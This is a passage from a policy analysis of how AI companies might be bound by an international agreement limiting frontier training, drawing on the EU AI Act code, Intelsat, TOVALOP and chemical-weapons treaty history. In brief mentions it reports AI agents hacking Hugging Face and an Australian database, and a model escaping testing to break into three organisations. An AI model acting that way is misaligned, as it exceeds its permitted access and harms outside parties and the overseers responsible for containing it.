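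Leaving companies out of the negotiations could therefore save time in the first stage but lose it in the third. The draft gives states 120 days from entry into force to gather the chips. Congress took about a year and a half after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force to pass the law that applied it to American companies, even though the chemical industry had supported that treaty. AI companies would be fighting to protect their main business. Consulting them beforehand might at least show which deadlines were impossible, though they would have an incentive to say that about every deadline.

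A more serious weakness is that the two leading states, the United States and China, could each block inspections of their own companies. The Executive Council needs consensus to approve an inspection of a suspected site and, apparently, to find that a state has broken the agreement. If one country blocked an inspection, the other would be left with its own intelligence, sanctions and, as a last resort, "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres.

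If the company were a party, the other country could bring a claim against it before resorting to any of these. That would help only if the tribunal could rule without the consent of the company's home state, and the draft gives no one that power. States unwilling to accept an independent judge for themselves may not want one for their most valuable companies either.

Penalties would come too late to stop an illegal training run. Under the draft, a state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half their rated speed could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the legal limit, in about 56 hours, so the model would exist before the explanation was due. The agreement therefore depends on having inspectors on site when the run starts.

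### Belfield's public–private partnership

Belfield also proposes a partnership in which companies would have a much larger role. The United States, its allies and companies would carry out frontier training as a single project, at facilities with extensive security. They would begin with a pilot, increase investment gradually, later absorb the remaining frontier projects, and finally make agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that such a project could be safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than rival projects run by technology giants or individual governments.

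Governments would have reason to want companies inside the project, because companies have the engineers and the experience of running huge training jobs, and could share the cost. Belfield expects the largest training run possible by 2030 to need about five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. Officials working on the project would also see worrying test results as soon as the engineers did.

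The partnership could also make a pause easier. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI trained their largest models together, one decision would stop that training for all three. In a later negotiation, China would have to verify the conduct of one Western project instead of several competing ones.

The disadvantages come largely from the same arrangement. Companies would want products to sell, and governments that had spent public money on the project would want results too. The officials who decide whether to halt a run would then belong to an organisation that needed the run to succeed. Companies would also have the most bargaining power at the start, when the pilot could not work without them, and might use it to secure terms that were hard to change later. A company that stayed out could keep racing until governments cut off its chip supply.

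China's response could matter more than any of this. A restraint agreement limits what both sides build, but the partnership would at first pool one side's resources. Belfield hopes a joint project would be less adversarial than a national one, but China might reasonably see an American-led project with hundreds of billions of dollars as a reason to speed up.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union has tried something between these two approaches. Companies helped to shape its code of practice for general-purpose AI and could choose whether to sign it, but the AI Act binds them either way. The Act covers models that can perform a wide range of tasks. It imposes extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report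 serious incidents. The code explains how to do this in more detail than the Act.

Independent experts drafted the code between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. These included developers, who also had their own workshops with the drafters. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory criticised these workshops as privileged access. Companies acted as advisers, while the experts kept control of the text. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline. With so many participants, it is hard to tell whether the companies caused the delay.

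About two dozen companies were on the European Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list. A year later, Meta's chief executive wrote the first draft of the White House accord, which Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, so companies evidently decide whether to sign each voluntary text based on its terms.

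Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it obeys the Act. A company that refuses, as Meta did, must still obey the Act and show this by other means. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, now expects developers either to have signed or to comply with the code's three chapters "another way".

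### What the safety chapter requires

The safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk and contains ten commitments. A company must write a safety framework and use it to examine at least four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It tests the model, estimates the remaining risk and goes ahead only if it judges that risk acceptable. It must also send the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release.

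The code requires a company to report within two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days if it was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Under rules like these, OpenAI would have had to report its agent's intrusion into the Australian database within days of discovering it.

The eighth commitment requires a company to assign responsibility for risk internally. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, describes four responsibilities that must be assigned: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For example, the board might oversee risk, a senior manager own it, a risk officer monitor it, and internal auditors check the other three. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing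 power. This commitment addresses a weakness in the companies' own safety frameworks, which fell furthest short of the best industry practice on governance.

Like the Seoul commitments, the code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the code, however, a regulator receives the full framework and can object to it. A company that weakened its threshold for halting development would have to show the new version to that regulator, which can fine it.

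### Enforcement by December 2026

The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Chinese business outlet Yicai adds in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) that the Commission can also demand documents and order changes, and that the Act covers foreign companies that offer their AI in Europe.

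Two incidents that summer tested the AI Office early. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had reached the internet during tests and broken into three organisations. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned about the first incident from a company blog post, according to Yicai. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act, so his complaint may be fair only about when the EU was told.

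The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents about the incidents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that the office judged the documents insufficient and used its formal powers to demand more. This is modest evidence against relying on companies' goodwill, because both had signed the code and had good reason to appear helpful.

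The Commission later asked both companies how many incidents there had been and what they had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So the EU has not yet fined anyone under these rules or taken a frontier model off the market.

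It is also uncertain whether the Act covers what happened, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the case think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. That argument is plausible because companies that sell one model while testing the next can hardly keep the two entirely separate, but a court may have to decide.

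A restraint agreement would have to remove this doubt, because its signatories would care most about what companies train and how they use unreleased models to build better ones. Companies do both before anything goes on sale. National laws that carried out such an agreement would therefore have to apply from the planning of a training run, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does.

### Whether penalties can change a company's decision

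A 3% fine may be too small to make a company halt. In the earlier example, a six-month halt cost the company $20 billion if its rivals carried on and $3 billion if they stopped too. If the company has annual sales of $40 billion, a quarter of them in the EU, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, less than the cost of halting in either case. Losing the European market for a year would cost up to another $10 billion in sales.

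Together these penalties come to $11.2 billion, which is still not enough to make the company stop alone. But they are far more than the $3 billion it would lose if its rivals stopped too, and the law can require them all to stop. Unlike a pledge by a single company, a statute therefore both penalises the company for going ahead and reduces what it loses by stopping.

Binding companies through law works only if the law covers the leading competitors. The EU can remove a model from its own market, but it cannot stop a training run in Texas or Hangzhou. A company could train as it liked at home and give up its European customers, or keep its best model for internal use. The governments that could stop such a run are mostly those of the United States and China.

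### Whether law is too slow or too ignorant

People who doubt that law can keep up with AI can point to the EU's timetable. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models more than five years later. If a restraint agreement took that long to implement, the models it was meant to prevent would probably exist by then.

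Lawmaking can take much less than five years, however. China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final rules took effect that August. The US government got two of Anthropic's models taken offline in June 2026 with a single order. Governments that are alarmed enough can act in days, though hurried rules may be crude or unfair. Much of the EU's time went on bargaining among its institutions and on grace periods for companies, and legislators could shorten both.

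A statute can also leave details to a body that moves faster, as the EU did when it put the technical requirements in a code. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could lower a compute threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Two national legislatures could not act that quickly. But each state would have to write its law so that the new threshold bound companies automatically, and many legislators would dislike giving that power to an international official.

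The complaint about ignorance is harder to answer. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is fewer than one evaluator for every hundred of the roughly 5,000 researchers at leading developers. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much compute a company has used and what its tests found.

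Limits on compute require the least expertise from regulators, which is a good reason to start a restraint agreement with those limits. For rules about testing, regulators will need much larger staffs and some help from the companies. They can get that help without making the companies parties to the agreement, either by consulting them, as the drafters of the EU code did, or by requiring them to answer questions.

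### Companies that would not sign

The best argument for binding companies through law is that it also reaches those that refuse to sign. Meta rejected the EU code but still has to obey the AI Act. Law also covers newcomers such as Meituan without an invitation. The companies least willing to sign are often the ones that others fear being overtaken by, so a rule that leaves them out also weakens the signatories' commitment.

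But a company that will not sign can still lobby against the statute, and it may succeed in the United States, where the president has rejected a slowdown and Congress would almost certainly have to legislate before a restraint agreement could bind companies. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, and the EU hopes this will improve the prospects for a global pact. Even so, a treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, and the president could still decline to ratify it. A statute would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

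## Companies that signed beside states: satellites and oil tankers

If Congress never passes such a statute, the companies could still bind themselves by contract. Satellite operators did this in 1964 and tanker owners in 1969, in contracts that ran alongside treaties between states. International law makes it hard for companies to join the treaties themselves.

### Whether a company can be a party in law

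Under the Vienna Convention, an agreement called an "accord" or a "compact" can be a treaty, but only if states conclude it. A second convention, adopted in 1986, covers agreements with organisations that states create, such as the United Nations. Neither convention covers agreements with companies.

In 1932 Persia, now Iran, cancelled a British company's oil concession. Britain took the dispute to the Council of the League of Nations, which mediated. In April 1933 the company and the Persian government signed a new concession. Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, and Britain sued at the International Court of Justice. Iran had accepted the court's jurisdiction only over treaties it joined after September 1932, so Britain argued that the 1933 concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty between the two governments.

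The judges disagreed and found, by nine votes to five, that they had no jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice's *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case* (1952) describes the concession as "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation", despite the League's part in the talks. Britain had not signed it, so Iran could not have claimed from Britain what the company owed.

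By the same reasoning, if Anthropic and the Chinese government signed an agreement on training limits, the United States would owe China nothing under it, even if American diplomats had arranged the deal.

A contract that is not a treaty can still fall under international law. After Libya nationalised the oil interests of two American companies in 1973 and 1974, the companies took the dispute to arbitration. TransLex's *Texaco Overseas Petroleum Company v. The Government of the Libyan Arab Republic* (1977) summarises the case, which the French jurist René-Jean Dupuy decided alone. The contracts provided for arbitration and applied Libyan law only where it agreed with the principles of international law. Dupuy held that such terms placed the contracts under international law, and that the companies could use that law to enforce their contractual rights. He did not call the contracts treaties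 or treat the companies as the equals of states.

Dupuy ordered Libya to carry out the contracts. Libya, which had refused to take part in the case, eventually settled by supplying $152 million worth of crude oil. In two parallel cases over the Libyan nationalisations, other arbitrators refused to order performance and left the companies with a claim for money. Orders to perform would matter more than compensation in a restraint agreement, because compensation does not remove a dangerous model.

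A company cannot be a party to a treaty as the Vienna Convention defines the term. But states can write an agreement that imposes duties on consenting companies, and can give a tribunal power over them. They have done something similar for the deep seabed, where mining companies sign contracts with an international authority and an international chamber can hear the disputes.

### Intelsat's two agreements

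Intelsat ran a worldwide satellite network for telephone calls and television. Congress decided in 1962 that a private American company should build such a network with foreign partners. That company was COMSAT, which gives its founding date as February 1963 (COMSAT 1978). In most other countries the state ran telecommunications, so the negotiators wrote one agreement for governments and another for whoever would pay for the satellites and use them.

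Governments signed the first of Intelsat's two founding agreements on 20 August 1964. That day, governments or the telecommunications bodies they had chosen also began signing the second, the Special Agreement. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) records that both took effect immediately. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, according to ITSO, the intergovernmental body that survives from it.

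The permanent arrangements took much longer. Conference papers in *Assorted Documents, 1968-1969* (1969) show that delegates were already discussing them in February 1969, but the texts did not open for signature until August 1971 and took effect on 12 February 1973. They could not have entered into force after 20 February, eighteen months after opening. The delay did little harm because the interim agreements kept the satellites running.

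The permanent treaty, printed in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), binds only states. Each state also had to sign a contract, the Operating Agreement, or designate a "telecommunications entity, public or private" to sign it. The United States designated COMSAT. Few other signatories were private companies. According to a statement in the U.S. Congress hearing *The ORBIT Act*, state-owned bodies represented virtually all the members. Intelsat is therefore more useful as a model for structuring a companion agreement than as evidence of how private companies behave under one.

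| Body | Who sat on it | Votes | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | States | One each | General policy, amendments to the treaty, relations with other states |
| Meeting of Signatories | COMSAT and the other signatories of the Operating Agreement | One each | Rules on access and charges, the limit on capital |
| Board of Governors | About 20 governors, for the largest investors and for groups of smaller ones | By investment share | Building and running the satellites |

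A signatory's investment share normally matched its share of the network's use. It contributed that share of the capital and, when revenue allowed, received repayments and a return. Votes on the Board were allocated by investment share, but no governor could cast more than 40% of them. A signatory with a 52% investment share would have lost 12 percentage points of the vote, which the other governors would have shared equally.

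If the Board could not agree unanimously, a major proposal needed the support of at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or of all but three governors. On a Board of 20, a company with 40% of the votes could prevent the two-thirds majority by itself. But it had no veto, because any 17 governors could pass the proposal regardless of how much they had invested, so the company needed three allies to block it.

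COMSAT also managed the network under a separate contract, which was to expire six years after the treaty took effect. An international staff then took over. Governments that depend on AI companies to run tests could copy this arrangement by hiring the companies' experts at first and setting a date to replace them.

### How Intelsat bound its signatories

If a signatory broke its obligations and did not fix the breach within three months of a formal notice, the Board could suspend its rights. The other signatories could then vote to expel it. When any signatory left, its government had to sign in its place, designate a successor or leave Intelsat too. This rule also reduced a company's leverage, because its government could sign the contract itself if the company refused.

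Disputes among signatories, or between a signatory and Intelsat, went to binding arbitration. But a dispute between a state and a signatory went to arbitration only if both agreed. If an AI agreement copied that exception, OpenAI could refuse to arbitrate a claim by China.

Intelsat did ask its members for restraint on one subject, separate international satellite systems. A member that planned one had to consult the Assembly first, partly to avoid "significant economic harm" to the shared network. The Assembly had six months to reply and could only make a recommendation. Systems built solely for national security were exempt.

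This restraint did not last. In 1984 President Reagan decided that more competition would serve the American national interest, and new satellite companies entered the market. They complained that Intelsat's intergovernmental status and its ownership by foreign telecommunications companies gave it unfair advantages. Decision-makers inside Intelsat also wanted to act faster. Congress made full privatisation the aim of its *Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (2000). Intelsat transferred its satellites and financial assets to a private company in July 2001, according to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004). The signatories received shares in that company.

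The shared network thus lasted 28 years under the permanent agreements, while members had good commercial reasons to keep paying for it. The duty to consider Intelsat before competing with it was much weaker, and the most powerful member set it aside once competition looked more attractive. Intelsat could work even though the Soviet Union stayed out and built its own system, but an AI restraint agreement could not work if the main geopolitical rival stayed out.

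### The tanker owners' contract

In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and polluted the English and French coasts. At the time, anyone seeking compensation for such damage generally had to prove that the shipowner had been negligent, according to ITOPF's *Our History*. Tanker owners responded with the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement concerning Liability for Oil Pollution (TOVALOP) and set up ITOPF, a federation, to run it.

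Seven oil companies, including BP, Esso, Shell and Texaco, drew up the contract while governments were preparing a treaty on the same subject, the Civil Liability Convention. An owner who joined promised to clean up after a spill or to repay governments that did so.

| | TOVALOP | Civil Liability Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Text agreed | 7 January 1969 | 29 November 1969 |
| In effect | 6 October 1969 | 19 June 1975 |
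| Time between | 9 months | About 5 years and 7 months |

ITOPF's 1977 tanker conference paper, *TOVALOP/CRISTAL. where we are and where we are going*, put TOVALOP's membership at 98% of the "Free World" tanker fleet, plus some Eastern bloc ships. Near the end of the agreement, members owned 97% of the world's tanker tonnage, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Hole appears in tanker spill cover*.

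Owners joined partly because the *Torrey Canyon* had made their industry look reckless, and because coastal states might otherwise have passed harsher laws of their own. Membership was also cheap. TOVALOP at first limited an owner's liability to $100 per registered ton or $10 million, whichever was less. For a ship of 61,000 tons, about the size of the *Torrey Canyon*, the limit was $6.1 million, which the owner could insure. Oil companies also wrote TOVALOP membership into their contracts for hiring tankers, so an owner who stayed out could lose business.

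TOVALOP was always a stopgap. It gave way to the Convention in each country that ratified, and 32 had done so by 1977. A revised Convention with higher limits entered into force in May 1996. That November, ITOPF's members voted to end the contract on 20 February 1997, according to the UK P&I Club's notice to shipowners, *TOVALOP* (1996). Owners also had a good reason not to continue, because a country that could claim under TOVALOP had less need to ratify the Convention. The contract may have slowed ratification in earlier years in the same way, though governments had other reasons for delay.

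Victims in countries outside the treaty lost this cover without a vote on it. The Oil & Gas Journal quoted an insurer's warning that nobody was sure what would happen next.

Tanker owners have since signed contracts that supplement the treaty instead of filling in for it. Gard's *Small Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement 2006* (2005), a marine insurer's circular, explains that two such contracts are meant to split the cost of spills equally between shipowners and the companies that receive the oil. The contract for small tankers, STOPIA, is explicitly "intended to create legal relations", according to the text on Law Insider. It also lets the treaty's compensation fund claim money from a shipowner, even though the fund never signed it. An AI contract could similarly let an international inspection body that hadn't signed it bring a claim against a company.

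### A companion agreement for AI

TOVALOP shared out a cost and Intelsat a service, whereas companies in a restraint agreement would give up an advantage. The legal structures of the two earlier agreements could still be useful. A companion agreement for AI might combine the following terms (the figures are invented).

| Subject | Possible term | Nearest model |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Each state designates every company on its territory that trains large models, and applies the same duty by law to any that refuses | Intelsat |
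| Main duty | No training run above the treaty's threshold without an outside test | The treaty itself |
| Claims | Any signatory or the treaty's inspection body may bring one | STOPIA |
| Arbitration | Three arbitrators decide, and one on permanent call can order a halt within 24 hours | Intelsat, but faster |
| Penalty | The company forfeits a deposit of $5 billion | None |
| Leaving | A company gives a year's notice, during which its home state must extend the duty to it by law | Intelsat |
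| Ending | The contract lapses in each country once national law covers the same duty | TOVALOP |

In the earlier example, the American company starts a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP without an outside test. The inspection body notices a jump in the data centre's power use and asks the arbitrator on call to order the company to stop. If the company ignores the order and the full tribunal finds a breach, the bank holding the deposit pays it over.

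Arbitration has to be quick. The training run would take about 69 days on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their rated speed. Under Intelsat's rules, the side answering a claim had 60 days to name an arbitrator, and the two sides' arbitrators then had another 30 to choose a president, so the company could finish training before the tribunal was formed.

The United States and China both belong to the New York Convention of 1958, under which national courts enforce arbitral awards made abroad. An American court would therefore be more likely to enforce an arbitral award against an American company than a Chinese court's judgment. Courts are less consistent about enforcing arbitrators' emergency orders, so national law should explicitly require them to do so. Competition law would also need an exception.

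### Where the agreement would fail

The $5 billion deposit is probably too small. If a company that breaks the agreement has a 60% chance of being caught and losing its deposit, the expected penalty is $3 billion. That only equals the cost of a six-month halt to the company in the earlier example, where its rivals stopped too. A company that trains while everyone else waits could gain far more than that. If its lead over its rivals were worth $15 billion, the deposit would have to exceed $25 billion.

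Few companies could set aside that much money, and insurers, though they cover spills, would not cover a deliberate breach. English and American courts can refuse to enforce a contractual penalty disproportionate to the interest it protects. The other signatories would argue that preventing a catastrophe justifies almost any sum, but a statute expressly allowing the penalty would be safer than relying on a judge to agree.

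The 60% may also be optimistic. Oil on a beach is easy to see, and investigators can usually trace it to a ship. A hidden training run leaves no comparable evidence, so the contract would depend on the treaty's inspectors to detect one.

Coverage of 97% would not be enough either. A tanker outside TOVALOP could pollute one coast without making the other owners' promises pointless, but if some AI companies refused to sign, the signatories might reasonably question why they were still waiting. Suppose the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s and the companies that refused had 3% of them. Those 300,000 chips, working together at half speed, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight days.

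Oil companies brought reluctant tanker owners into TOVALOP by hiring only members. Nvidia and the large cloud companies could do the same by refusing to supply AI developers that did not sign. This would put pressure on companies that rent American chips. Developers such as Meituan that train on Chinese chips would feel much less pressure, and whether they joined would depend on the Chinese government.

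Governments could undermine the contract even if every company signed. If Washington ordered a company to train a model for military use, the company would obey and argue that the order excused its breach. China could not hold the United States to a contract that the United States had not signed, for the same reason that Britain lost its case in 1952. Sanctions might also bar an American company from paying a penalty that benefited a Chinese rival. They were a concern in the tanker contracts too, and the *Small Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement (STOPIA) 2006 (as amended 2017)* (2017) defines "Sanctions Risks". These are reasons to use the contract to supplement a treaty between states, not to replace one.

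A contract about incidents would have a better chance, because it would share a cost, as TOVALOP did. AI companies could promise to pay for damage when their agents break into someone else's computers, without requiring the victim to prove negligence. Such a contract would have given Hugging Face a direct claim after OpenAI's agents hacked it. Insurers could price the risk, and customers could demand membership, as the oil companies did. Companies could also fund a joint testing centre in proportion to the computing power they use, with a cap on votes like Intelsat's to keep the largest from controlling it.

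Neither arrangement would limit what a company trains, but liability would give it a financial reason to test its agents more carefully. If AI companies moved as quickly as the tanker owners, the liability contract could take effect within nine months, while governments were still negotiating the limits on training.

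## Industry in the negotiations on chemical and biological weapons

A limit on training would depend on inspectors checking what happens inside privately owned data centres. Arms control offers few precedents for such inspections. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, reports that most earlier treaties had little direct effect on private companies, and names inspections of missile factories as a rare exception.

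The Chemical Weapons Convention went much further and opened ordinary chemical plants to inspection. From 1995 to 2001, governments also negotiated a protocol, or supplementary treaty, to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The protocol would have sent inspectors into drug and biotechnology plants. No company was a party in either case. The chemical industry advised the negotiators early and later lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The American drug industry had much less say in its government's position and objected to important parts of the protocol, which failed.

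| Stage | Chemical Weapons Convention | Protocol on biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 1980 to September 1992, about 12 years | January 1995 to July 2001, about 6½ years, with no adopted text |
| Ratification | September 1992 to 29 April 1997, about 4 years and 8 months | Never began |
| Implementation | From 29 April 1997; inspectors reached American companies in 2000, and the last declared stockpile was gone in 2023 | Never began |

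### How the chemical industry came to help

In 1978, before the multilateral talks had properly started, the US delegation invited the Chemical Manufacturers Association to advise it. *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker 1998) calls this farsighted and says it built trust on both sides. Trade associations in Australia, Western Europe and Japan advised their own governments.

In the 1960s the American chemical industry lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of poison gas in war. Its reputation then suffered badly from the herbicide Agent Orange and from the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands. Supporting a ban on chemical weapons was a way to repair that reputation. By 1990 a subsidiary of Occidental was refusing to sell the US Army an ingredient for nerve gas.

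The negotiators needed the industry's help because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Banning it would have hurt ink makers, but ignoring it would have left an obvious gap. According to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*, the talks had stalled in the 1980s over how to separate such chemicals from harmless ones and how to verify the result.

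Australia called a conference of governments and industry in Canberra in September 1989 to break the deadlock. The world's chemical manufacturers issued a seven-point statement there supporting an early treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that American, European, Japanese and Australian companies had spent months privately negotiating the statement, and that developing countries were the last to agree. Libya and Syria, both suspected of having or developing chemical weapons, boycotted the meeting.

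Governments and companies also held trial inspections at working plants, including one in the United States in early 1989. Such trials can show whether inspectors can confirm what a plant makes without learning how it makes it, which is hard to settle through discussion alone. By June 1992, the draft treaty devoted an article and three parts of its verification annex to industry, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992).

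### How the treaty reaches a chemical plant

Suppose an American company makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year for ink. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds the United States, and a 1998 US law passes the duty on to the company.

1. The company makes more than 1 tonne, so it must declare its production to the Commerce Department. The US government sends the declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspection body.
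2. It also makes more than 10 tonnes, so the OPCW may inspect the plant routinely. The OPCW gives the US government at least 48 hours' notice, and American officials accompany the inspectors.
3. The inspectors have up to 96 hours to compare the plant and its records with the declaration. They mainly want to know whether any thiodiglycol has gone missing and whether the plant is making something it did not declare.
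4. If the company refuses entry, the government can ask a court for a warrant. The 1998 law set the civil penalty for obstructing an inspection at up to $25,000.

Any member state can also demand a challenge inspection of a site it suspects, whether or not anyone has declared that site.

The rules on "managed access" protect trade secrets during a challenge inspection. Managers may turn off computers, lock up documents, cover equipment with cloth and specify where inspectors take samples. In exchange, they must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in some other way. If the company hides a reactor because its design is secret, for example, it might offer purchase records or a sample from the outlet pipe instead. Tucker credits the Chemical Manufacturers Association with a large part in shaping these provisions, and says they won the association's "unqualified support"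 for the treaty.

Some countries prepared early. Australia passed its implementing law in 1994, three years before the treaty took effect, and its foreign ministry, DFAT, publishes a guide for chemical producers on inspections. The United States was much slower, even though its chemical industry supported the treaty, and OPCW inspectors did not visit American industrial plants until 2000.

### The fight in the US Senate

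In November 1993, President Clinton sent the Chemical Weapons Convention to the Senate, where it needed a two-thirds majority. The chemical association, which represented 193 companies with more than 90% of American capacity for basic chemicals, supported ratification, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. An association of smaller manufacturers and the main drug and biotechnology associations also supported it. The treaty would affect about 2,000 companies.

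Approval was difficult despite this support. *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) describes a contest driven mainly by party politics and a Republican split over foreign policy. By late August 1996, with an election approaching, Republican Senate staff were refusing to meet the industry's lobbyists. The White House withdrew the treaty from consideration in September.

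The push for US ratification revived after 31 October 1996, when Hungary became the 65th country to ratify. The treaty would now enter into force six months later, with or without the United States. Because the treaty restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, the chemical association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. Opponents noticed this commercial interest, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the association hoped to sell more chemicals to countries such as Iran.

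At a Senate hearing on 15 April 1997, opponents of the treaty claimed to speak for business. Fred Webber, the president of the chemical association, was the only witness on the panel who represented companies that would face routine declarations and inspections, and he testified in favour. The Senate approved the treaty nine days later by 74 votes to 26.

Tucker calls the industry's endorsement crucial to this result. Krepon and colleagues give more weight to Clinton's late campaign and to concessions that the Republican leader, Trent Lott, extracted from him. These accounts are compatible, because the treaty would have failed if eight supporters had voted no, and several might have done so if chemical companies had confirmed the opponents' warnings about the cost to business.

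The White House accepted 28 conditions that the Senate then attached to the Chemical Weapons Convention. One barred inspectors from taking samples out of the United States for analysis. Krepon and colleagues think this condition may have been meant to protect business and military secrets, although the treaty already protected them. They feared that China, Russia and Iran would impose the same restriction. The concession came mostly from White House staff. Industry support can therefore help a treaty pass a legislature without preventing the legislature from weakening it.

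### The drug industry and the biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons but, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes, has no formal way of verifying compliance. In September 1994 its members agreed to negotiate one. They recognised the problem of trade secrets from the beginning. Their mandate, quoted in Dando's *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol*, required measures to protect "sensitive commercial proprietary information".

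American drug companies were already wary of foreign inspectors. Earlier that year the State Department had arranged for Russian officials to visit a Pfizer plant in Indiana, as part of an exchange of visits to suspected weapons sites. It handled the visit poorly, which made the companies more suspicious.

The pharmaceutical industry's trade association, PhRMA, endorsed the aims of the biological convention in May 1996 but feared that inspections would expose its members' secrets and damage their reputations. Tucker reports that the genetic sequences in the microbe that makes human insulin were worth more than $1 billion. An inspector could carry away a sample of such a microbe much more easily than a chemical reactor. PhRMA also worried that newspapers would report an inspection as evidence of guilt. In a July 1998 paper, quoted in BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review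 Conference 2011*, it warned that compliance would affect the cost and availability of medicines.

PhRMA would accept only challenge inspections, and only if three-quarters of a council of member states approved each one. It also wanted the inspected company to have the final say on what counted as a trade secret. Under the chemical treaty, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-state council vote to stop it. If the biological council had been the same size, the proposals would have worked as follows.

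| Rule | Votes needed | States that could stop an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| The chemical treaty's rule | 31 to block | 31 |
| US proposal of January 1998 | 21 to approve | 21 |
| PhRMA's proposal | 31 to approve | 11 |

Under PhRMA's rule, a suspected state would have needed only ten friends on the council, if it had a seat itself.

The argument over routine visits was harder to resolve. Most European governments wanted random visits to declared plants, to check declarations and discourage cheating. PhRMA replied that cheats would work at secret sites, so visits to declared plants would expose honest companies without catching any cheats. The US government was divided along similar lines. The Defense, Energy and Commerce departments wanted less intrusive inspections, while the National Security Council staff wanted more intrusive ones.

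PhRMA met the council's staff in September 1997 and pressed them to settle on a position. The government did so in January 1998 without consulting PhRMA on the details. The drug companies still got much of what they wanted, because the American plan ruled out random visits, required a vote to approve each challenge inspection and promised managed access. The companies objected mainly to a new kind of compulsory "clarification visit", for cases where a country's declaration looked wrong or incomplete. When negotiators circulated a paper on these visits that summer, the heads of the industry's associations wrote to three senior officials to object, as Seachrist reported for the news service BioWorld.

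Tucker warned in early 1998 that the poor relationship with PhRMA could derail ratification in the Senate. Contact later improved. In a joint paper with the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which supported a strong protocol, PhRMA agreed that managed access should apply to all activities on site. But the two still disagreed on routine visits, which would take place without an accusation. FAS considered them essential, while PhRMA thought their value did not justify the risk.

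### The rejection of July 2001

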